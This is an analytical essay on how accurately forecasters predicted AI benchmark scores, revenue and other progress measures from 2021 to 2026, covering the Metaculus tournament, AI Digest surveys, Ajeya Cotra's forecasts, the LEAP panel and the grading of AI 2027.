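### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

The questions in Open Philanthropy's tournament had deadlines from six months to more than six years away. They covered benchmarks, computing power, numbers of research papers, and economic measures such as the value of technology companies. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023.

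He checked where each outcome fell in the Metaculus community's distribution, counting faster progress as higher. He found no evidence of bias across all the questions together.

Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of papers, so their errors partly canceled out. They also slightly overestimated the economic measures, though by no more than chance could explain. A July 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI had found weak signs that forecasters expected too much progress, so they had not consistently underestimated progress before the surprises of 2022.

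Prieto considers the possibility that AI improves on tests faster than expected while its effects on the world lag behind, but doubts that all the other measures are very informative about AI. One computing measure covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers within six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they don't cover the spending and attention that followed.

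The forecasts weren't very accurate. Prieto uses a logarithmic score, which rewards putting more probability near the outcome and gives zero to a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus.

Forecasts were no more accurate when the outcome was closer in time. They were also no more accurate on questions with more forecasters, perhaps because every question had at least 25.

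The biggest misses included questions about computing power, the economy, and benchmarks for text and images. Forecasts that were too optimistic tended to be far off, with the outcome falling below the community's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. A calibrated forecaster would see outcomes between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as outcomes below the 10th. Unlike the 2022 MATH result, the biggest surprises didn't seem to come from announcements just before the deadline.

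### Why the benchmark forecasts were too low

Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may have made some of their forecasts too narrow. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who published his predictions, thought there was a 40% chance that a better interface would have put the 2022 MMLU result inside his 90% interval. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

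Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, also did poorly, though it didn't have that limit. Steinhardt paid the group about $2,500 to predict the MATH record for 2026, and it gave roughly a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%. Because the record score rarely goes down, the group must have thought such a score at least as unlikely for 2022. Its fee also makes it harder to blame the low forecasts on Hypermind's small prizes.

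Hypermind also displayed current scores. A participant in the later rounds suspected that this pulled uninformed forecasters' estimates toward those scores, an error called anchoring. Anchoring would explain why forecasters expected MATH to rise by only about 6 points from 6.9%. But they overestimated the score on altered images, which anchoring alone doesn't explain if that record was also rising. Forecasters also had some reason to stay close to the current value, because doing so was hard to beat across the questions FRI scored.

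Some forecasters may not have known the current score. Around July 2022, early in FRI's tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that a MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Steinhardt thinks they hadn't seen Minerva's score of 50.3%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. Checking for new results would have prevented much of that error, whatever their views on AI.

New methods better explain the original surprise on MATH. When forecasters made their 2021 predictions, the published results came from models that answered without writing out intermediate steps. Minerva wrote them out, and according to *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, generating many answers to each problem and submitting the most common one added almost 17 points. Even without that gain, Minerva would have scored about 33%, far above the 12.7% forecast.

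Nobody in 2021 could have confidently listed all of Minerva's improvements, but forecasters could have given more probability to improvements they couldn't foresee. One commenter on the results gave the example of LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. He argued that because few methods had been tried on MATH, forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, though he admitted he was saying this in hindsight.

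A wider distribution would have improved Prieto's overoptimistic forecasts too, whereas raising every forecast would have made them worse. On MATH in 2023, raising the forecasts would have improved Hypermind's but worsened Steinhardt's and Metaculus's.

The choice of benchmarks probably explains part of the apparent bias. All four AI outcomes in FRI's table involve language or mathematics, where language models were improving fast. In Steinhardt's contest, the forecasts for the two vision tests were within four points of the results. Contests with more questions about vision, robustness or physical tasks might have shown a smaller bias, or none.

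A forecasting track record also depends on who makes the predictions. *2025 in AI predictions* reviews public predictions about 2025 made from 2023 onward and finds that most overestimated progress. It notes that people who make bold public claims about the near future are more likely to be optimists. The organizers of the 2021 and 2022 contests reduced this bias by choosing the questions and inviting people to answer them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a later survey with fixed questions were mostly close to the results.

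## Forecasts made one year ahead for 2025 and 2026

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran the survey that produced those accurate medians. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, it asked people where AI would stand at the end of 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. All the questions were optional, so each has fewer than 421 answers.

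AI Digest recruited respondents through its X account, mailing list and networks. Some well-known AI researchers shared their own forecasts, which may have drawn in their followers. According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents reported professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of that group had five years or less. Half of respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. So the respondents were mostly people who followed AI closely and already expected it to advance fast.

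### Five benchmark forecasts

The last column of the table gives the share of respondents' 80% credible intervals that contained the result.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
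| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

RE-Bench comes from METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own. A system scores 0 if it does no better than the code it starts with, and 1 if it matches a solution by human experts. The median forecast of 1.1 was therefore for a superhuman score within about a year, and it came true. However, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 covered only five of the seven tasks the question named. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 might have done better, but nobody had published results for them.

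On the other four tests, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change from the starting scores would have been off by 40.

The largest error was on Cybench. The survey materials listed 35% as the best score so far, because AI Digest didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If forecasters had expected the same rise from the correct starting score, they would have predicted 72%, halving the error. Many respondents also thought developers would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because those would invite scrutiny.

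On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 7 points too high. Some respondents argued that developers train specifically for this test, and some that scores rise fast once they are no longer near zero. Both claims are premises of the argument for superhuman scores within a year, and here they led people to expect too much. Some respondents also started from 71.7%, OpenAI's figure for its new model o3, which AI Digest didn't count because o3 had five attempts at each problem. Under the survey's rules, the record at the end of December 2024 was 62%.

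Epoch doubts that faulty problems kept the score near 80%, because models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI has since turned against the benchmark, citing faulty test cases and models that had seen the solutions in training. A model that has memorized the official solution can pass a test case that wrongly rejects other correct solutions, so faulty problems could still keep models that haven't seen the solutions below 87%.

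### The effect of o3 on the FrontierMath forecasts

OpenAI announced o3 three weeks after the survey opened and reported a FrontierMath score of about 24%, up from the previous record of 2%. Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 forecast before the announcement and 275 after it, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026).

The median of the early FrontierMath forecasts was around 30 points too low, and o3 had passed it before the forecast year began. The median of the later forecasts was about 10 points too high. The overall median was 40%, within a point of the result, but it overstates the forecasters' success because neither group's median was that close. With a different mix of early and late respondents, the same beliefs would have given a worse overall forecast.

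The later group also started from a misleading score. OpenAI had measured the 24% itself, but the question depended on Epoch's own tests, where o3's best score was 18.7%. A forecaster who expected the record to double would have predicted 48% from OpenAI's figure and 37% from Epoch's.

An Epoch researcher made a similar mistake in May 2025, when he expected the score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. He thought even 75% was reasonable because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. He now thinks he gave too much weight to o3's jump in score. He also concluded that a problem's level is a poor guide to whether AI can solve it, partly because a model can sometimes guess the answer from an informal argument without doing the full mathematics.

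### Calibration in 2025

Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 80% intervals contained the result, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. Everyone was forecasting the same five outcomes, though, so the hits and misses were not independent. If all the respondents had given the same interval for Cybench, the share for that benchmark would have been either 0% or 100%, however good their judgment was. The figures show that a typical respondent's ranges were about wide enough for 2025, but not whether the same people would do as well in a year with a bigger surprise.

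The five outcomes weren't independent either. Epoch notes that scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because the benchmarks partly measure the same general ability. AI Digest also found that people who gave high forecasts on one question tended to do so on most others.

Fewer than 40% of the people who answered each benchmark question gave a valid interval, and they may have been the more careful ones. Even so, they did badly outside benchmarks. The survey asked for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning the latest month's revenue times twelve. The median forecast was $16 billion, almost half below the actual $30.4 billion, and only 57.7% of the 80% intervals contained the result. Respondents' benchmark forecasts were mostly close, whereas forecasters in the earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated benchmark scores and slightly overestimated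 economic measures.

The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave respondents a low starting figure. It put combined revenue at $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but Epoch puts it at about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, so revenue also grew faster than they expected.

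### Short and long timelines

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but they were no more accurate. Their accuracy scores averaged −0.014 across the five benchmarks, compared with +0.059 for the others. Higher scores are better, and individuals ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

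Two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what they mean, which helps explain the result. Epoch gives the example of Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Erdil expects human-level AI to take decades, partly because he considers benchmarks a poor guide to how close it is. Someone who holds that view has no reason to predict low scores, and a year of rapidly rising scores doesn't prove them wrong.

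### Results that changed

Epoch first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the median forecast's error from about 6 points to about 13. The 85.8% interval coverage for OSWorld probably dates from before the correction. If so, the correct figure is likely lower, because the new result is further from the median.

The test also changed during the year, because its maintainers revised most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live information from the web. The year-end score was therefore partly based on tasks that differed from the ones forecasters could see when they answered.

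Another question was whether OpenAI would rate one of its models as a high risk for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median forecast was 30%. After OpenAI changed its risk categories in April 2025, AI Digest wrote that it would have to resolve the question as ambiguous, which would have left the forecast without a score. The final resolution was "yes", which gave the median forecast a Brier score of 0.49.

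Lifland decided how each question resolved and chose the scoring method. He had also made forecasts, so he kept his name off the leaderboard. The organizers published the reasons for each resolution, which lets others check them but doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a follow-up survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up programmers. Those questions were still unresolved in November 2026.

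Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI timelines, came third in the 2025 survey. She made her forecasts a week before the o3 announcement. They were too low on FrontierMath but too high on nearly every other benchmark. She also predicted revenue of about $17 billion. On 14 January 2026 she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

One of Cotra's forecasts concerned METR's time horizon, which measures an AI system's ability by the length of the software tasks it can do. A 50% time horizon of five hours means the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert five hours. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Cotra forecast 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster than that trend. She gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of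 more than about 40 hours.

In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. One more doubling in the remaining ten months would bring it to 24 hours. In a March review, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December.

METR may not be able to confirm that. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours and the model solved 14 of them at least once. That range already includes the 24 hours Cotra forecast, so anyone judging her forecast would have to rely on METR's central estimate. Cotra, who now works at METR, doubts that her colleagues can make enough long tasks to measure the best systems at the end of the year.

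She also forecast that the top score on Epoch's general index of AI ability would rise from 154 to 169. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used 161 as the current value in August. Stronger models have come out since, and the forecast is still unresolved. Her forecast of $110 billion in combined annualized revenue for the three companies, with a 60% range from $60 billion to $300 billion, is also unresolved.

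In each of five areas, Cotra also named a task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. The table gives her August 2026 assessment, from a second review on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
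| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding with 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a longer film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a crude two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a high-quality text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

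AI progressed fastest in mathematics. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the July Olympiad, and AI found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open research questions. Cotra at first thought her journal forecast had also come true. But it specified writing a paper "from scratch", and readers doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to do that unaided.

Cotra's probabilities imply that about five of the ten tasks should be done by the end of December ($5 \times 0.8 + 5 \times 0.2$). At a steady pace, one would expect about three by mid-August. The actual count by then was between two and five, depending on whether one counts the visual novel, the birthday party and the journal paper. Cotra judges that AI is completing the tasks 30% to 50% faster than she predicted, but the count alone doesn't show that. She bases her estimate on how close the unfinished tasks seem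 and how far AI has exceeded the mathematics threshold.

Cotra delegated much of the grading to two AI models, Fable and Sol, which gave opposite verdicts on the birthday party. In the August review, the *Slay the Spire 2* task ends with a comparison to a top player after 50 hours of practice, a limit that the January version didn't specify. Cotra points out that she picked tasks that are easy to describe precisely, and that AI tends to do better on those.

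She also gave a 10% chance to a much bigger change, that by the end of the year the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. She gave a 0.5% chance to people permanently losing control of AI. In March she wrote that the 10% had begun to seem slightly high in January but now felt about right again. A forecast of 24-hour tasks had proved far too low, but this hadn't changed her 10% estimate much.

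### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in a three-year survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Unlike the AI Digest respondents, the experts include prominent scientists, economists and policy researchers whom FRI sought out.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey round held from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems, reaching the level forecast for 2030 about five years early. Under the question's rules, the result for 2026 can't be lower than 33%.

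The error looks smaller when measured in problems solved. According to a reader's comment on FRI's article, the set had 15 problems, and the four leading models had each solved one when the panel answered. On that count, the 14% forecast corresponds to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Together, the earlier models had already solved three different problems.

A test this small also makes the best score jumpy. A model with a 20% chance on each problem would solve at least five of 15 about 16% of the time. If four such models each took the test, the chance that at least one reached 33% would be

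$$1 - 0.836^4 \approx 51\%.$$

Real problems differ in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide. But the question is based on the highest score on any set, so a forecaster should have allowed for lucky results as well as better models.

In the round from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task at which a system succeeds four times out of five. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the longest such horizon by the end of the year:

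| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 3 hours |
| Record when the survey opened | 1.5 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, added on 8 May | 3.1 hours |

The new result passed the public's median forecast three days before the survey closed. It was 18 minutes short of the experts' median and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters', with more than seven months left. The question is still open, but the final figure will reach those medians unless measured progress nearly stops.

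The panel's longer-term forecasts no longer follow the 2022 pattern, in which AI experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did. The median superforecaster expected a system to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, while the median expert expected it in 2030.

### The grading of AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. In February 2026 the group graded its numerical predictions for 2025. For each one, it estimated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. At 50%, a change that takes six months in the scenario takes a year.

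AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the pace forecast in the AI 2027 scenario. The worst benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. The best score was still below 85% at the end of the year.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged *AI 2027* more favorably. It compared the forecast of 85% with Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 82% in September and called the two remarkably close. But the AI Digest survey put the record at 80.9% three months later, so Claude presumably scored 82% under rules that the survey excluded.

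The 65% figure also depends on how one combines the predictions. The AI Futures Project first averaged within categories, such as computing power and revenue, and got between 58% and 66%. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group rejected this method because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which it considers a less direct sign of AI progress.

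Even the forecast can be unclear. The group published a graph of METR time horizons with an error in the curve. Progress in 2025 was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but 104% of the pace in a corrected version of the group's model. The published curve seems the fairer standard because it was the only one readers could see in 2025.

The low grade for how much AI speeds up software research has a different cause. AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of 2025 after a METR experiment found that AI tools had slowed down experienced programmers. In replies to readers, it conceded that this arguably made the grade too harsh, because the error was mostly in the estimate of the starting point.

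By August 2026 the group's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, and it used 75% for its own timelines. Some of the increase may reflect faster progress in 2026. But the group had also left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, so the difference between the two estimates doesn't measure how much progress sped up.

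### Whether forecasters improved

Dividing the rise that forecasters expected by the actual rise gives a percentage that can be compared across years. A figure below 100% means they underestimated the rise.

| Forecasters | Benchmark and deadline | Expected rise in points | Actual rise | Expected ÷ actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypermind | MATH, June 2022 | 5.8 | 43.4 | 13% |
| Hypermind | MATH, June 2023 | 13.8 | 19.3 | 72% |
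| Hypermind | MMLU, June 2023 | 5.0 | 18.9 | 26% |
| Metaculus | MATH, June 2023 | 23.7 | 19.3 | 123% |
| Metaculus | MMLU, June 2023 | 15.5 | 18.9 | 82% |
| AI Digest | SWE-bench Verified, December 2025 | 33.0 | 25.9 | 127% |
| AI Digest | Cybench, December 2025 | 27.0 | 47.0 | 57% |
| AI Digest | OSWorld, December 2025 | 35.5 | 48.1 | 74% |
| AI Digest | FrontierMath, December 2025 | 38.0 | 38.7 | 98% |
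| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | about 7 | at least 27 | at most 27% |

The 2025 forecasts were much better than the 2021 forecasts for MATH, but only about as good as Metaculus users' 2022 forecasts. Most of the improvement came in a single year, after Minerva. Accuracy also varied widely between groups in the same year. Hypermind's forecasters expected a quarter of the rise in MMLU scores, while Metaculus users expected four-fifths of it. The LEAP experts' forecasts were far off, within a year of the AI Digest survey's accurate ones.

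Self-selection may explain some of this difference. People who sign up for an AI forecasting survey probably follow new results more closely than a panel of busy experts. Their optimism also made their forecasts more accurate in 2025, but it would have made them too high if progress had stalled. Nobody gave both groups the same questions, so the difference could also come from the benchmarks. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) was harder to forecast than SWE-bench Verified because its scores started near zero and it had few problems.

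The annual State of AI Report has a longer record of one-year predictions, which it grades itself. Of 69 predictions, it counts 33 (48%) as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The tally doesn't measure calibration, because a 48% hit rate would be impressive for long shots but not for safe bets.

So far 2026 looks less predictable than 2025. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that AI coding had advanced faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster who had thought 2026 would be a bit slower than 2025 now expected it to be faster. In November the newsletter writer Zvi complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people who were shortening their timelines should have done so months earlier.

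Reviews made partway through a year exaggerate this pattern, however. The best published score rarely falls, so a forecast that is too low can fail as early as February, while those that are too high stay open until the deadline. Results passed Cotra's time horizon forecast and the LEAP experts' programming forecast early. The AI Digest median forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was too high, but it could still have come true until the last day of 2025.

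## How to judge a claim about the coming weeks or months

The trend in scores is a much weaker guide to the next eight weeks than to a whole year. A year usually includes several model releases, so the effects of early and late releases on a forecast tend to cancel out, while eight weeks may include only one release or none.

### Trends and jumps

Epoch AI's general index of AI ability combines more than 50 benchmarks, so it should rise more smoothly than scores on any single test. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or 2.3 points every eight weeks. The table lists the models that led the index from August 2025 to April 2026, using Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores. If several leading models came out on the same day, the table shows only the one with the highest score.

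| Release date | New leader | Index | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | – |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.48 | 0.48 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.43 | 2.95 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.72 | 1.29 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.85 | 1.13 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.91 | 2.06 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.29 | 3.38 |

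Over the whole period the record rose about 16 points a year, close to the trend. But it didn't change in the eight weeks after GPT-5 came out, and it rose 5.4 points in the eight weeks that ended with GPT-5.5 Pro.

A single release can also change the scores on many tests. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) for 11 July lists new results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked first on chess puzzles and second on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, but only 59th of 158 on a test of detecting nonsense. Forecasts can suddenly go out of date, as they did when Google published its MATH score on resolution day and when OpenAI announced o3 partway through AI Digest's survey.

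### The chance of a new record within eight weeks

Epoch AI found that 17 models led its index between February 2024 and June 2026, each for a median of about seven weeks. If records arrive at random and at a constant rate, the chance that the current one survives halves every seven weeks. The chance of a new record within $t$ weeks is then

$$1 - 2^{-t/7},$$

which is about 55% for eight weeks.

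Most claims need more than a new record, because the score also has to cross a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2.5 points above the current record. Two of the six rises in the table were that large, or one in three. If only one record in three is large enough, the median wait triples to 21 weeks, and the chance within eight weeks falls to

$$1 - 2^{-8/21} \approx 23\%.$$

Someone confident that AI will reach a superhuman score on one of these benchmarks within eight weeks needs a specific reason, such as knowledge of a coming release.

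A record that has stood for two months is more likely to fall soon than the formula implies, because several companies release models fairly regularly. The formula assumes that a record is no more likely to fall after two months than on its first day. At that constant rate, a quarter of the records should have lasted more than 14 weeks, but none after GPT-4's did. About two-thirds fell within eight weeks, somewhat more than the predicted 55%. All five that lasted longer fell within the next six weeks, though under the formula each had only a 45% chance of doing so.

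The 23% also leaves out the chance that two smaller rises cross the threshold together, as the releases of December and February nearly did. The rate of new records may be quite different on a single benchmark than on a general index, especially if developers have stopped reporting scores on that benchmark.

Epoch AI counts any rise in its index as a new record, and it periodically recalculates old scores. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. Epoch's later table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead again, at 161.29 to 161.00. A bet on a new record by the end of June could have paid out for a lead that later disappeared. A question about the index should specify a minimum margin and the date on which the judge will read the scores.

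### Six claims about 2025

*2025 in AI predictions*, the review of mostly overoptimistic forecasts mentioned earlier, grades six claims that people made during 2025 about that year. Three of the claims had deadlines six months away or less.

| Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI will write 90% of code | 3 to 6 months | False in the relevant sense |
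| @kimmonismus | An improved version of the AI agent Manus will replace half of white-collar jobs | 6 months | False |
| Testingthewaters | A small model that keeps learning will match GPT-4, with effectively unlimited context | 6 months | False |
| @chatgpt21 | 75% on Humanity's Last Exam | End of 2025 | False |
| Miles Brundage, AI policy researcher | AI will become capable of causing a very serious incident | End of 2025 | Likely false |
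| Gary Marcus | No system will solve more than four of a list of hard tasks | End of 2025 | Correct |

The only correct claim was that something would not happen. The grade for Brundage's claim is less certain than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. The reviewer marked Brundage's claim down because there was no strong sign that it was true, but Brundage was predicting a dangerous capability, which AI could have without anyone using it to cause harm. The grade for Humanity's Last Exam is correct, although the reviewer used a score of 37.2% when higher ones existed by December. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 74.2% with tools for that model, which was released in November 2026, about ten months after the deadline. Even that score would have narrowly missed the threshold.

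Three failures out of three are weak evidence that claims about the next six months are always wrong. The reviewer calls the list a "convenience sample", and bold public claims tend to come from optimists. Suppose 100 people forecast a benchmark score, their guesses average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the result is 60%. The group's average was right, but the five highest guesses will average about 80%. A reviewer who collects the forecasts that attracted attention will find mostly those five and conclude that forecasters are far too optimistic.

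Dull forecasts, such as a rise of two points by June, rarely make it into such a list, whether or not they come true. The bias can also run the other way, because after a surprising success people look for whoever predicted it and forget everyone whose equally bold prediction failed.

### Amodei's 90%

In an interview in March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. Some press coverage dropped the "may", including a photo caption in Fore's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025) that has him saying AI would be writing all code in a year.

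The prediction was unclear about whose code he meant and how to count it. If he meant all the code in the world, it was clearly false by September. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* used a more generous reading that covered only Anthropic. Seven months after the prediction, it estimated that AI had written about 50% of the lines that Anthropic's staff had merged into shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting scripts that people run once and discard would bring AI's share across the company closer to 90%.

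The review of 2025 predictions rejects the number of lines as irrelevant. That is a fair criticism of the measure, since AI can easily produce code of little value, but it is harder to defend as a way of grading the claim, because "90% of the code" most naturally refers to an amount of code, usually counted in lines. By that measure the prediction still failed, though by less than if one counts the value of the work. After six months, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F.

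Amodei disagreed. He told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Like Alexander in 2022, he declared his own prediction correct by a standard that an outside judge found too loose.

Redwood Research guessed that reaching 90% would take nine to 15 months instead. In January 2026, about ten months after the prediction, Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, according to Fortune (2026). If Cherny was right, Amodei's prediction was only a few months too early. But this was another informal remark from inside the company, Cherny didn't define what he was counting, and the earlier remarks had turned out to be exaggerated.

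### Inside knowledge and incentives

An AI company employee who says that AI will soon pass a test may already have seen an unreleased model pass it. If so, the claim is closer to a leak than a forecast, and it deserves more weight than an outsider's trend line.

Insiders can know a model's benchmark scores before its release. Anthropic gave METR internal data for a November 2026 report on the company, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models had finished training between July and October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to the newer,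 unreleased models.

Many outsiders had expected much less. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, reports that three months earlier even the most bullish AI Futures Project forecaster had given a pace this fast less than a 4% chance. Zvi argues that company insiders had been talking publicly about a pace this fast and that people should have believed them.

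He has a point, but METR's figure is uncertain. Adding other companies' models to the data lowers it to 1.4, according to Globaia. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the details could help others go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

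Insiders can also misjudge what they see every day. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

People who make these claims may also gain if others believe them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes that month's releases as well timed for the offering. A company preparing to sell shares benefits from appearing to progress fast. Critics and newsletter writers have incentives too, because confident predictions of failure attract readers.

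An incentive to make a claim weakens it as evidence, though the claim may still be true. Its strength depends on how much more likely the speaker is to make it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a chief executive would announce a coming breakthrough 90% of the time when one is coming and 60% of the time when it isn't. The announcement multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$, which raises the 23% from the waiting-time example to 31%. If the executive would make the announcement only 10% of the time when nothing is coming, perhaps because they have staked a lot of money on precise terms, the odds rise ninefold and the chance becomes 73%.

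### What a model can do and what gets published

Until 2026, forecasters could often assume that a developer would soon release its best model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they were using it to find and fix software vulnerabilities before any public release. Anthropic said it first needed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

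In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how this complicated independent testing. When a question triggered the safeguards, most evaluators got a refusal. They could count it as a failure or let Opus 4.8 answer instead. Artificial Analysis recorded Opus 4.8 taking over on about 8% of the tasks in its index. Outsiders couldn't independently test Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic didn't release it publicly.

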